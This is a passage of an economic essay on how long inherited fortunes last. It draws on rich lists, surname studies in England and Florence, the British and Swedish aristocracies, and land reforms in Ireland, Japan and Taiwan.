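But the list's average was rising quickly, so much of this was dilution. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the original families' wealth grew about sixfold over the 32 years, counting each family until it left the list. They compare this with a 28-fold gain on a portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, assuming no spending or taxes. They describe the 28-fold gain as adjusted for inflation, but one of their footnotes implies that it isn't. Prices rose about 2.5-fold and average income less than fourfold, so the typical family on the 1982 list probably got richer after inflation and gained on the average American.

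The families' wealth grew about 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the portfolio. Spending, taxes and gifts to charity could explain the whole gap, even if the families invested well.

Older fortunes did worse. The fortunes of the ten richest families of 1918 shrank by 5.3 percent a year relative to average income until the families disappeared from later top-ten lists. At that rate, a fortune's relative size halves in 13 years. The rate is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that a family that dropped off one of the older lists had only half the wealth needed to stay on it. The Rockefellers fell from nearly 2 million times average income in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014. But the 2014 figure covers only David Rockefeller, the last family member on the list, and there are now hundreds of Rockefellers.

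### The missing billionaires

Haghani and White (2023), in *The Missing Billionaires*, estimated how many billionaire households old American fortunes could have produced. A family that had $5 million in 1900, invested it in American shares and spent 2 percent of it a year would have produced about 16 billionaire households by now. If a quarter of the country's roughly 4,000 millionaires in 1900 had done this, there would be about 16,000 such households. But Forbes counted just over 700 American billionaires in 2022, and hardly any of them could trace their money to a millionaire of 1900, according to the book extract in Powell (2023), *The puzzle of the missing billionaires*.

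The calculation assumes that families invested everything in what turned out to be one of the world's best stock markets and spent much less than their dividends. Excluding dividends, American share prices rose roughly 600-fold over the period, so a family that spent every dividend would have about $3 billion today, or nearly $200 million for each of the 16 households. Living on dividends therefore explains most of the missing billionaires, but it doesn't explain heirs who have nothing.

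Haghani and White blame families for not cutting their spending when their wealth fell and for making investments that were too large for the risk. White told Entrepreneur that wealthy families also diversified poorly and paid high fees. The tally of missing billionaires doesn't trace the 4,000 families, so it can't show how often each mistake occurred.

Their best evidence on risk comes from an experiment by Haghani and Richard Dewey, who gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each. The players had half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew had a 60 percent chance of landing on heads, and winnings were capped at $250. More than a quarter of them lost everything, and only about a fifth reached the maximum. Powell reports that over 90 percent should have reached it.

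The size of the bets made the difference. Suppose a player starts with $25, always bets on heads, and gets 60 heads in 100 flips. Betting 20 percent of the money each time turns the $25 into about $187, ignoring the maximum. Betting half each time leaves 84 cents, even though every bet was favorable. An heir who keeps most of a fortune in one good company takes a similar risk.

### English surnames over five generations

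Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, collected the wealth at death of 21,618 people with 634 rare surnames, each held by no more than 40 people in 1881. (Their 2015 article uses 18,869 people and reaches the same main conclusion.) They sorted the surnames into groups by the average wealth of the people with each name who died between 1858 and 1887, and followed each group.

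The table gives typical wealth as a multiple of the average for everyone who died in the period. Both figures are averages of logarithms, so a few enormous estates don't dominate them.

| Year of death | Rich surnames | Prosperous surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1858–1887 | 187 | 21 |
| 1888–1917 | 27 | 12 |
| 1918–1952 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1953–1987 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1999–2011 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The rich surnames lost most of their advantage but were still well ahead more than a century later. Not all of them had started out very rich. Most Victorians left almost nothing, so 187 times the average was only about £1,900, excluding land and buildings. At 3 percent, that would have paid about £56 a year, slightly more than the average wage of around £45.

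Economists measure the persistence of wealth with an elasticity, which is the share of a percentage difference in wealth that passes to the next generation. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one father is 10 percent richer than another, his children will be about 5 percent richer on average. When Clark and Cummins matched individual fathers with their children, they found an elasticity of 0.43, or 0.50 if they counted only fathers whose estates went through probate. When they compared surname groups, it was about 0.74. After four generations, a family that started out 100 times richer than average would still be 4 times richer if the elasticity were 0.74, but only 17 percent richer if it were 0.43.

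Clark and Cummins explain the gap with two equations:

wealth = underlying status + luck

child's status = b × parent's status + new influences

Only status passes to the next generation. Luck makes an individual father's wealth a poor measure of his status, which lowers the elasticity between fathers' wealth and their children's. In a large surname group, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the elasticity is close to b, a little over 0.7.

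If wealth simply passed from parent to child with an elasticity of 0.43, the elasticity would be 0.19 between grandfathers and grandchildren and 0.08 over three generations. The actual figures were 0.29 and 0.26, close to the 0.31 and 0.23 that the model's two equations predict.

Other economists dispute this reading. Chetty and colleagues argue that distinctive surnames mostly measure how fast ethnic groups converge, and several later studies failed to confirm some of Clark's predictions, according to *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021). The English sample does include many immigrant names, such as the Huguenot Bazalgette. But this criticism matters more for how far the 0.74 applies to ordinary families than for the table, which only records what happened to people with these names.

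### Florence over six centuries

In 1427 the Florentine Republic surveyed the property of about 10,000 households to raise taxes for its wars with Milan. Barone and Mocetti matched about 800 of the surnames to 52,000 people who paid tax in Florence in 2011. They estimated the average wealth and earnings for each surname in 1427 and tested how well these predicted the modern figures.

The elasticity was about 0.04 for earnings and 0.02 to 0.03 for wealth. Taxpayers whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile in 1427 now earn about 5 percent more than those whose surname ranked at the 10th, and have about 12 percent more real estate wealth. At these elasticities, a 12 percent wealth gap today implies that the gap in 1427 was at least fortyfold.

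This remnant is tiny, but larger than even the English surname figures would predict. Over six centuries, or about twenty generations, an elasticity of 0.74 per generation would leave only about 0.002. A remnant of 0.02 or 0.03 requires an elasticity of around 0.83. Barone and Mocetti also found that surnames explained more of the variation in income in 1427 than they do now, which suggests that families changed position more slowly before industrialization.

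A link this weak could easily be a product of the method. Some modern Florentines share a surname with a family of 1427 but descend from later immigrants. To test whether such false matches could explain the link, Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one. Families that left Florence or died out are harder to account for, because more than half of the original surnames have no modern match. If ancestral wealth had no effect in the missing families, the wealth elasticity would fall to about 0.01.

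### Why both findings can be true

A family can drop off a rich list and stay well above average for generations. The Forbes 400 covers roughly one American in a million, and a family that lost 99 percent of a $1.5 billion fortune would still have $15 million. In England, the typical member of even the rich surname group had fallen below the 80th percentile by the fourth generation. People at that level are comfortable, but few could live on their investments.

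In one American study, 13.5 percent of people whose grandfather was in the richest 0.1 percent reached the top 1 percent themselves, according to InvestmentNews' *What history says about the fleeting fortunes of America's wealthiest families*. Among those whose grandfather was at the 98th percentile, 4 percent did. The grandchildren of the richest group were over 13 times as likely as average to reach the top 1 percent, but more than 86 percent of them did not.

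A passive rentier's inheritance lasts as long as it provides enough income to live on. Rich lists are far too strict a test of this, and surname averages are too lenient.

### The claim that 70 percent of families lose their wealth

Financial advisers often say that 70 percent of wealthy families lose their wealth by the second generation and 90 percent by the third. Fortune (2026) repeated both figures in May. If a generation lasts 30 years, the figures imply a hazard rate of nearly 4 percent a year, several times higher than most estimates for endowments.

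InvestmentNews traces the claim to a study of 3,200 families by the Williams Group, a consultancy. But according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business description of *Preparing Heirs*, by Williams and Preisser, 70 percent of attempted inheritances end in "loss of the control of assets". Heirs who sell a company, for example, lose control of it but can keep its value.

According to Lorica Partners, Jim Grubman, a consultant to wealthy families, traced the statistics further back to John Ward's 1987 book *Keeping the Family Business Healthy*. Ward studied companies, and his best-known finding is that only 13 percent of family businesses survive through the third generation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports a similar figure from a recent Goldman Sachs paper, with about 12 percent still under family control. Neither figure measures family wealth. A family that sells its factory for $50 million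 and buys shares counts as a failure, although it may be richer and safer than before.

Grubman told Investment Executive, in *Advisors must improve how they work with wealthy families*, that the profession should stop using old, questionable data. On the podcast Planning & Beyond, he said better research points to a more positive outlook. He sells advice to rich families, as do many of the people who repeat the 70 percent figure, but his motives don't affect his main point, which is that a survival rate for firms doesn't measure how many families became poor.

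### What division does to a fortune

If a fortune of 100 units earns 4 percent a year after inflation, taxes and fees, and the family spends 3 percent, the fortune grows 1 percent a year, or about 35 percent over a 30-year generation. In this example, the heirs marry people with no wealth of their own.

| Rule | After 30 years | After 60 years | After 90 years | After 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
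| Two equal heirs, wealth of each | 67 | 45 | 31 | 21 |
| Three equal heirs, wealth of each | 45 | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Eldest child takes everything | 135 | 182 | 245 | 330 |
| Eldest takes four-fifths | 108 | 116 | 125 | 135 |

The family as a whole has 330 units after 120 years in each of the first three cases. But with three children per generation, 81 people share it. A researcher who looked up any one of them would find 96 percent less wealth than the founder had, even though nobody had wasted anything.

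Dividing a fortune becomes much more dangerous when heirs try to live as their parents did. The founder spent 3 units a year. If one of three heirs inherits 45 units and spends the same amount, the money runs out in about 23 years. One of two heirs, with 67 units, would run out after about 58 years. Some spending that looks reckless may therefore come from families whose expectations shrank more slowly than their shares.

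### How primogeniture and entail work

Primogeniture gives the eldest son all or most of the family's land. Until the end of 1925, English law applied this rule to land whose owner died without a will. Primogeniture prevents the halving shown in the table, but it makes the whole fortune depend on one person in each generation.

Suppose every heir has a 20 percent chance of squandering everything. If the fortune passes to one heir at a time, it has a 51 percent chance of reaching a fourth heir. If every parent instead divides the money equally between two children, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one branch of the family still has its share to pass on to a fourth generation of heirs.

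Cornelius Vanderbilt, the richest man in the world when he died in 1877, left 95 percent of his fortune to his eldest son. According to Haghani and White, Vanderbilt gave no instructions on how to invest or spend it. When 120 of his descendants met in 1973, none of them was a millionaire.

An entail deals with this risk by stopping the heir from selling or dividing the estate. In the classic English form, an owner granted land to a man and "the heirs of his body". Each holder could live on the rents but could not sell the land or leave it to anyone else. By the late fifteenth century, lawyers had learned to break entails with fictitious lawsuits. From the seventeenth century, landowners used an arrangement called strict settlement instead.

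Under a strict settlement, the owner made his son a tenant for life, who received the rents but could not sell the estate. The estate would then pass in full to the son's eldest son, who was usually not yet born. The rule against perpetuities stopped the owner from binding anyone further ahead. When the grandson turned 21, he and his father could together end the restrictions. But the father usually persuaded him to resettle the estate, often in return for an immediate allowance. An estate could stay under these restrictions for centuries, but only if every generation agreed to renew the settlement.

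The settlement normally also promised an income to the owner's widow and lump sums to his younger children, and heirs often mortgaged the land to pay them. In the last row of the table, younger children receive a fifth of the estate each generation, and after 120 years the main heir has 135 units instead of 330. That is still more than the founder had, but the fortune would have needed to reach about 1,080 to keep its share of an economy growing 2 percent a year.

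Entail protected families from overspending by forcing them to keep nearly everything in one asset. If rents fell, a life tenant could not sell his fields and buy shares. Parliament gave life tenants a general power to sell in 1882, though trustees had to hold the proceeds for the next heirs. The next section covers the wills and land records of British titled families, which show how well these arrangements worked.

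### Assets, education, marriage and careers

Changes in inheritance tax help show how much of the persistence came from inherited assets. Britain's top rate was about 4 percent for people who died between 1858 and 1887, but averaged 69 percent between 1960 and 1993. If families had stayed rich mainly by passing on property, surname groups should have moved toward average wealth much faster in the later period. Clark and Cummins found no sign that they did. Rich families may have avoided much of the tax through trusts and early gifts, but they would have had to avoid nearly all of it for assets alone to explain the result.

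The same surnames were also heavily overrepresented at Oxford and Cambridge in 1830–59 and still slightly overrepresented in 2010–12. This educational advantage faded at about the same rate as their wealth, with an elasticity of around 0.73 per generation. Clark and Cummins conclude that families pass on a general "social competence". That label explains little, because it could include schooling, contacts, inherited ability or the confidence that comes from having money.

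In Florence, people were more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if families with their surname had done the same work in 1427, although the effects were very small. Assets still seem to have mattered there, since the gap in wealth today is more than twice the gap in earnings. Parents can pass property directly to their children, who still have to build their own careers.

Marriage could have mattered as much as either. If every heir in the example above married someone with an equal inheritance, as Parisians did on average, each couple would have 330 units after 120 years with two children per generation and 65 with three. If the spouses brought no wealth, those figures would be 21 and 4. The English surname averages include some of the wealth from marriage because they count wives who took their husbands' names, but nobody can separate it from the rest.

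None of these studies measures how much each channel contributed, but the English tax evidence suggests that many descendants stayed ahead partly through their own work. If so, heirs who lived only on their inheritance probably fell back faster than the surname averages show. Families that lost their property in a revolution provide a cleaner test, since they had only skills and connections left to pass on.

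## What probate and land records show about the British aristocracy

British titled families had primogeniture and strict settlement to keep their estates whole, and the House of Lords to block laws that threatened them. They lost much of their political power between the 1870s and 1911, and later sold much of their land. But no government in Britain confiscated their property, as happened to nobles in Russia, or bought out their estates for the tenants, as in Ireland. They are probably the best-documented landed class to lose its dominance without such measures, so they are worth comparing with humans in an AI economy.

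### Who owned the land in 1873

In the 1861 census, only 30,766 people described themselves as landed proprietors, and critics such as John Stuart Mill used the figure to attack the land monopoly. According to Hyder's *The Case for Land Nationalisation*, Lord Derby thought the real number was probably ten times as high and called for an official count. The resulting survey, the 1873 Return of Owners of Land, found 921,316 landholders in England alone.

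Most landholders owned less than an acre. The historian F. M. L. Thompson calculated that 363 owners with at least 10,000 acres each, usually titled, held 24 percent of England's farmland. Another 3,000 or so, usually untitled gentry, held 29 percent. Less than 0.4 percent of landholders therefore owned more than half the farmland.

### Falling rents and the freedom to sell

Farm prices fell from the late 1870s as railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain. In *Victorian agriculture in Devon* (Moor than meets the eye, 2017), an index of all farm prices drops from 104 in the 1870s to 75 in the 1890s, and the price of wheat fell by about half. Landlords had to cut rents by about as much as farm prices fell. The average rent per acre fell 29 percent between 1877 and 1901 (Jones, Burchardt and Tranter, *The survival of three large agricultural estates on the north Hampshire-south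 Berkshire border*, 2024). On the Holkham estate in Norfolk, rents fell 45 percent between 1873 and 1894, and the estate still had trouble finding tenants.

Debt made these losses much worse. Suppose an estate collected £10,000 a year in rent and owed £5,000 in mortgage interest and payments to relatives. If rents fell 29 percent, the owner's remaining income would fall 58 percent, from £5,000 to £2,100. Many owners were probably in this position, since one observer claimed in 1847 that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged.

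But the depression reversed only part of an earlier boom in rents. Figures in Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, show that rents tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell 27 percent by 1910, to about twice their 1790 level.

The Settled Land Act of 1882 gave life tenants the power to sell their land. This did not make anyone poorer, and it let families diversify, but few people wanted to buy land at the time. In 1885 the 8th Duke of Marlborough, whose Blenheim estate was heavily in debt, said that half the land of England would be for sale the next day if there were any demand for it. His son instead brought money to the estate by marrying Consuelo Vanderbilt, Cornelius's great-granddaughter.

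### The House of Lords and death duties

Landowners lost political power in stages. The secret ballot of 1872 made it harder for them to control their tenants' votes, and a reform in 1884 gave the vote to most male householders in the countryside. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget in which David Lloyd George, the Liberal finance minister, proposed new taxes on land. After two general elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 ended the Lords' veto over taxes and limited them to delaying most other laws.

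Death duties on large estates had begun to rise before that. The government introduced a new estate duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8 percent on estates over £1 million. The last column of the table shows what each top rate would cost a family that paid it once every 30 years.

| Year | Top rate | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1918 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1920 | 40% | 1.7% |
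| 1941 | 65% | 3.4% |
| 1950 | 80% | 5.2% |

Most families paid less than this. The top rate applied only to the largest estates, and owners could avoid the duty by giving property away early enough or, increasingly from the 1920s, by using trusts. Still, a duty costing 1.7 percent a year would take more than half the yield on land, which Thompson put at about 3 percent in the 1920s.

Lloyd George agreed to abolish the special taxes on land in 1920, when so many aristocrats were selling that people expected the market to settle the land question, according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2010). Landowners also attracted less hostility between the wars, partly because farming was doing so badly. They became less resented as they lost power, whereas Tocqueville's account of France would suggest the opposite. One reason may be that many farmers now owned their land instead of renting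 it from a lord.

### War deaths and the sales of 1918–21

Aristocrats died at an unusually high rate in the First World War. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), the historian David Cannadine estimated that one in five of the peers and peers' sons who served died, compared with one in eight of all who served. Farmers Weekly's *How farming suffered post-WW1 from government's 'great betrayal'* lists the loss of sons as a common reason for selling land. But when an heir died, the estate usually passed to a brother or cousin, and Parliament reduced the death duties on the estates of men killed in the war. The deaths may explain why some families gave up their estates, but not a loss of wealth across the whole class.

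Thompson claimed in 1963 that as much as a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after the First World War. Nairn reports in *Landed England* that Thompson considered this the greatest transfer of land since the dissolution of the monasteries. Cannadine agreed, and considered only the dissolution and the Norman Conquest comparable in scale.

The figure of a quarter rests on thin evidence. It came from estimates in the property press, and the government had no count of its own. When asked in 1928 how much farmland had been sold since 1920, the agriculture minister replied that he had no information, according to Hansard (1928), the record of parliamentary debates. The historian John Beckett repeated Thompson's figure in 1986, but he and Michael Turner later re-examined the sales and doubted that they were nearly that large. Even an accurate total would not show how much land the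 aristocracy lost, because some of the buyers were large landowners too.

Selling was often a good decision. In 1921 the government repealed its price guarantees for grain, the price of wheat halved, and rents fell another 26 percent by 1936. Tenants who had bought their farms at the top of the market bore much of that loss. Thompson put the return on securities in the 1920s at 7 to 8 percent, so an owner who sold £100,000 of land could have raised his income from £3,000 to at least £7,000. His grandchildren might have regretted the sale, because farmland prices rose at least sixfold in real terms between the 1930s and the 1970s, while inflation eroded the value of British government bonds.

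### How many estates survived

Jones and colleagues note that all 26 ducal estates shrank between 1877 and 1966, but only four disappeared, or about 0.2 percent of them a year. Dukes were the richest landowners, so lesser families probably did worse. Beckett found that about half of large landowning families still held all or much of their core estate in 1980, a century after the depression began. This implies a loss rate of about 0.7 percent a year, within the range for well-designed endowments.

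Jones and colleagues studied three estates of roughly 9,000 to 16,000 acres that survived the interwar years and still operate. The Earl of Carnarvon subsidized one of them, Highclere, with income from land and collieries elsewhere. The Duke of Wellington had a family trust, estates in Europe and annuities the state had granted to the first duke. Few of the half-dozen small estates around the duke's survived beyond the Second World War. An owner with several sources of income could wait out bad years that forced a neighbor to sell.

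Nobody knows exactly how much land the aristocracy owns now, partly because the official register omits some estates that have not changed hands for generations. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 percent of England. That would be a little more than half of what the 3,363 largest owners held in 1873, although the two groups differ slightly.

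### What peers left when they died

Land records can't show whether a family that sold its land became poorer or just bought shares. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, used probate records instead. They found the estates of 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in those years.

In today's money, the average peer's estate was worth over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million after the Second World War. It recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. The median peer was a millionaire throughout. Much of the recovery was due to the very richest peers. The yearly average was highest in 2016, at £70.5 million, when the sixth Duke of Westminster died.

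Peers lost far more relative to the economy. British output per person grew roughly fivefold over that century, so an average estate of £15 million at the end was only about 15 percent as large, relative to output per person, as one of £20 million had been at the start. Most of that fall came from economic growth rather than from estates shrinking.

Bond and Morton found that peers' estates grew during the agricultural depression, even though farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value. They infer that many peers had already diversified out of land. This is plausible, but the records are a poor test because they leave out most of the land. Probate values excluded all land until 1894 and settled land until 1926, and Bond and Morton excluded it from the later figures for consistency. A peer whose shares rose while his settled land halved in value would therefore appear to have grown richer.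 The records are fairly good evidence that aristocrats had other wealth, but they only weakly support the finding that aristocratic fortunes had no link with land prices.

The date of the decline also depends on the method. Bond and Morton group peers by the year they took their titles, and find that estates began to shrink with those who took them around 1922. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier paper using probate records for the same period, found no serious decline until the Second World War. It also found that businessmen with new peerages, who were much richer than the old landed peers, kept the average up between the wars. Cannadine's older families may therefore have been in financial trouble well before the average fell.

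After that, peers' wealth declined along with that of the rest of the rich. Cummins found in *Where Is the Middle Class?* (2021) that the richest 1 percent's share of England's wealth fell from 73 percent in 1892 to 20 percent in 1992. In one of Bond and Morton's regressions, a 10 percent fall in the average wealth of the richest 1 percent was associated with a 9 percent fall in peers' estates. These records probably overstate the decline because they omit trusts. Cummins attributes 20 to 32 percent of the decline among the richest Britons to hidden wealth, according to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*.

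### Whether power or wealth went first

Farm rents fell decades before the Lords lost their veto, but peers' total fortunes held up until afterwards, when they fell heavily. Cannadine thought that by 1900 land no longer brought political influence and was becoming a political target, which gave owners less reason to keep it. In Thompson's account, land sales did not surge until 1910, when owners feared the taxes in Lloyd George's budget.

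The Lords' veto may have delayed taxes on all rich people, but it probably could not have stopped them after 1918. The top death duty doubled within a decade of the Lords losing the veto, but Britain had a world war to pay for, and France also raised its estate tax sharply in the same period. Businessmen who had never sat in the Lords lost wealth along with the aristocrats.

Peers also kept more influence than "decline and fall" suggests. The Conservatives, whom most of them supported, governed for most of the interwar years, and hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords until 1999, when Parliament removed all but 92. Britain is therefore a test of what happens to owners who lose their dominance, which is much milder than losing all power.

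### Why landowners missed industrial growth

In 1810 the average English gentleman was more than three times as rich as the average merchant or industrialist, but by 1875 he was 16 percent poorer than the average merchant or industrialist. Doepke and Zilibotti explain this reversal with a model in which parents shape their children's patience and taste for leisure to suit the lives they expect the children to lead.

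A simplified example shows how patience works in the model. Suppose a child can choose between two careers. One pays 3 in each half of life, while the other pays 1 in the first half and 6 in the second. If the child values later income at a fraction β of present income, the careers are worth

steady career = 3 + 3β

rising career = 1 + 6β

The rising career is better than the steady career if β, the weight a person puts on future income, is above two-thirds. Raising β by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the value of the rising career but only 0.3 to the steady one. Parents who expect their child to become a craftsman, with years of badly paid training, therefore have more reason to teach patience, and a patient child is more likely to choose such a career. Over generations, patience grows in craftsmen's families but not in landowners' families, who live on steady rents. The effect depends on poor credit markets,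 because people who can borrow against future earnings don't need to be patient to choose the rising career.

A child who will live on rents will have plenty of free time, so his parents also teach him to enjoy hunting or music, which makes work less attractive to him. These differences mattered little until industrialization rewarded people who saved and worked hard. The model predicts that the industrialists' descendants will become leisured too, once they can live on inherited capital.

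Some of the evidence fits well. Most Cambridge students were landowners' sons, including younger sons with no estate to run, yet a study of graduates between 1752 and 1849 found none who went into business or banking. Third-generation business owners did clearly worse than founders. New business peers also lost their lead over old landed families, although heavy taxes on the largest fortunes could also explain this.

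Doepke and Zilibotti consider other explanations. Falling land values can't be the main one, because landowners were falling behind industrialists even while rents were rising. Lack of experience doesn't explain much either, since 22 percent of industrialists were the sons of farmers. A social rule against gentlemen making money is harder to rule out, because it predicts nearly the same behavior as a taste for leisure. The evidence shows that landowners' sons avoided business, but it can't show whether they disliked the work or feared losing status.

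### Coal, docks and city land

The model is less able to explain landowners who profited from industry. Mines, canals and railways needed land, so landowners should have had an advantage, as Doepke and Zilibotti acknowledge. Some used it. The second Marquess of Bute, who owned land in the South Wales coalfield, opened a dock at Cardiff in 1839 to ship coal. The Grosvenors, later Dukes of Westminster, owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia in London.

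Some of this income required hardly any work. A mining company paid the landowner a royalty on each ton, or rent for the colliery. Income from Carnarvon's Shelford estate rose from just over £10,000 in 1919 to £16,675 in 1924, after the rent paid by the colliery there more than doubled. Grain prices were collapsing at the time. Bute's dock, by contrast, was a large and risky investment.

City ground rents are even harder to reconcile with a theory that landowners were impatient. On a typical London estate, the owner leased plots to builders for up to 99 years at a low rent, and the buildings became the family's property when the leases ended, so his great-grandchildren inherited streets of houses. Few investments require more patience, though the owner may have had little choice, because settlements often stopped him from selling.

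The idea that landowners lacked the spirit of capitalism therefore explains why so few founded factories better than it explains which families stayed rich. Minerals under an estate, or its closeness to a growing city, probably mattered more to whether a family stayed rich. In Rubinstein's count, only 7 percent of British millionaires who died between 1900 and 1939 came from the landed elite. But probate values excluded settled land for most of that period, so the count probably misses some landed millionaires.

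Even these claims depended on the state. In 1938 Parliament nationalized the ownership of coal. The royalty owners could not refuse the sale, but unlike the monasteries they received compensation, about £66 million in total.

### The Swedish nobility

Swedish records include land and subtract debts, so they avoid the main gap in the British ones. *The Wealth of the Richest* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2017) uses more than 200 nobles' estates for each of four years.

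| | 1750 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobles' share of private wealth | 29% | 10% | 5% |
| Average noble's wealth, as a multiple of the national average | 60 | 29 | 19 |
| Share of noble wealth held by the richest tenth of nobles | 70% | 81% | 82% |

Swedish nobles gradually lost their legal privileges. Commoners gained the right to buy tax-exempt noble land in 1789 and 1809, and the reform of 1865–66 abolished the nobles' separate house of parliament. Nobody confiscated their estates in this period. By 1900 about 40 percent of nobles were poorer than the average Swede, up from roughly a tenth in 1750, but the richest were still mostly great landowners.

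In Sweden, unlike in Britain, land remained an excellent investment. Its price rose about sixfold after inflation between 1800 and 1900, and large owners switched to sugar beet, dairy and meat when grain prices fell. Titled nobles held 69 percent of their assets in rural property by 1900, up from 37 percent in 1750. Untitled nobles moved more into loans and shares and ended up with about a fifth as much wealth as titled nobles on average. They had also started poorer, so their choice of assets may not explain the gap.

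The nobles' share of wealth fell mostly before 1850, when Sweden had little modern industry and nobles still had their own house of parliament. By then, farmers and the middle class together owned about 80 percent of private wealth, up from just over 50 percent a century earlier. The great estates lasted longer, and in 2004 old noble families were still 31 of Sweden's 50 largest holders of arable land.

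## Land reform and the removal of absentee landlords

The relative wealth of British and Swedish nobles declined mainly because other people's wealth grew faster, and because of taxes and debts. In the twentieth century, many governments deliberately removed landlords, usually to turn their tenants into owners. The landlords' compensation ranged from about 25 years' rent in cash to nothing.

### How governments took the land

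A land ceiling limits how much land one person can own. Egypt set its ceiling at 200 feddans in 1952 (a feddan is about an acre) and lowered it to 100 in 1961 and 50 in 1969. The state takes whatever is above the limit, normally by compulsory purchase, in which the owner can't refuse to sell and the government sets the price.

Rent control lets owners keep their land but reduces their income from it, and can make the land cheaper to buy later. In Ireland, a law of 1881 let tenants ask a court to review their rent every fifteen years. Mc Carthy (2017), in *From landlord to rentier*, reports that the first reviews cut rents by 21 percent on average and the second by 19 percent, so a rent of £100 before 1881 would have fallen to £64 after 1896. Taiwan capped rents at 37.5 percent of the harvest in 1949. According to the government magazine Taiwan Review, rented land then sold for much less than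 vacant land because a buyer could not farm it himself.

Few governments could afford to pay landlords in cash, so most paid in bonds. Landlords then had to rely on payments from the government that had just taken their land.

### How inflation turns a purchase into confiscation

Suppose a government values a field at 1,000 and pays with a ten-year bond. Each year it repays 100 of the principal, plus 4 percent interest on what it still owes. If savers want a real return of 4 percent and inflation runs at a constant rate i, the bond's value when the landlord receives it is

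value = sum of [payment in year t / (1.04 × (1 + i))^t]

Without inflation, this comes to exactly 1,000. If the government fixes the price three years before it issues the bond, inflation divides the real value by a further (1 + i)^3. The table shows what the landlord gets as a share of the original price.

| Inflation per year | Bond issued immediately | Bond issued three years later |
|---|---|---|
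| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 79% | 69% |
| 10% | 65% | 49% |
| 50% | 24% | 7% |
| 100% | 13% | 2% |

At 100 percent inflation the landlord loses nearly everything, even if the government makes every payment on time.

Japanese officials worked out land prices for the country's land reform in the autumn of 1945 and used the same formula until the reform ended. *Postwar Recovery, 1945-49* (Ohno, 2024) describes triple-digit inflation from 1946 to 1949. According to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, the government's price for 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen when officials set the land prices to more than 6,200 yen in 1950. By then, the official price of an average paddy field was worth about 5 percent of one year's crop, compared with roughly two years' crops at the 1945 price of rice. The government let tenants pay for the land over 24 years, but few of them probably needed that long.

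### Ireland's buyout

Irish landlords did much better, mainly because they could refuse to sell. George Wyndham, the British minister responsible for Ireland, ruled out compulsory purchase and offered terms that both sides would accept. Nationalists and unionists both supported his Land Act of 1903. The Act paid landlords a cash bonus, which one Liberal critic called a bribe to satisfy the House of Lords.

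Under this act and later ones, tenants had bought 9.2 million acres for £82.3 million by 1921, according to Mc Carthy. *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909* gives a higher total of just under 11 million acres. Landlords received about 22 years' rent on average, plus the 12 percent bonus, which their creditors usually could not claim. *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013) notes that this act paid landlords in cash, while earlier acts had paid them in government stock.

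For land with a rent of £100, the landlord therefore received about £2,490. Invested at 3.5 percent, this would pay £87 a year, perhaps close to what he had kept after the costs of managing the estate and collecting rent. The tenant borrowed the whole price from the state and repaid £72 a year for about 68 years. But the courts had already cut many of these rents. If the rent had fallen from £100 before 1881 to £64 by the time of the sale, the landlord got only about 14 times the original rent, before the bonus.

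Many landlords put the money from their land into bonds and mortgages and became more passive. The trustees of the Duke of Leinster, Ireland's premier peer, sold his estate in 1903. The investments paid £23,650 a year in 1905 and about £31,600 in 1922, but the cost of living had doubled, so the income bought about a third less. Death duties and payments to relatives then reduced the fortune to £546,829.

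In Mc Carthy's model, the trustees keep spending the same real income as in 1922, and the money runs out by 1978. The model isn't a record of the trust's accounts, and it ignores changes in bond prices and income tax, but Mc Carthy thinks most of the actual fortune has gone too.

### Japan and Taiwan

Japanese landlords had little chance to bargain because the country was under Allied occupation. General Douglas MacArthur ordered the government to help tenants in December 1945, and parliament passed the main reform law in October 1946, according to Williamson's *Land Reform in Japan* (1951). An earlier Japanese law would have let resident landlords keep about five hectares of rented land, but the occupation authorities considered it too weak. The government eventually bought 1.74 million hectares, according to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform*, by the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry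 and Fisheries.

Many landlords sued, but the Supreme Court ruled that the reform was constitutional. Ouchi says some fell into poverty, while others still had forests or investments outside farming. Landlords and their children were also fairly well educated, and many found professional work or jobs in village offices and farm cooperatives. Education may have helped them after they lost their property, as with the English families with rare surnames.

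The Nationalist government that carried out Taiwan's land reform had moved there from mainland China in 1949, after losing the civil war, and few of its officials owned land on the island. King, in *Taiwan*, says this migration created some of the conditions for reform. Local landlords still lobbied hard against the main reform law of 1953 and succeeded in limiting it.

Under that law, 194,823 families bought 139,240 hectares, according to Taiwan Today. A landlord could keep three hectares of medium-grade paddy and received two and a half times the yearly main crop for the rest, 70 percent in bonds and 30 percent in shares of state companies. The bonds paid in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years, with 4 percent interest. Taiwan Review contrasted them with Japan's bonds, which paid in cash and made the purchase there look almost like confiscation.

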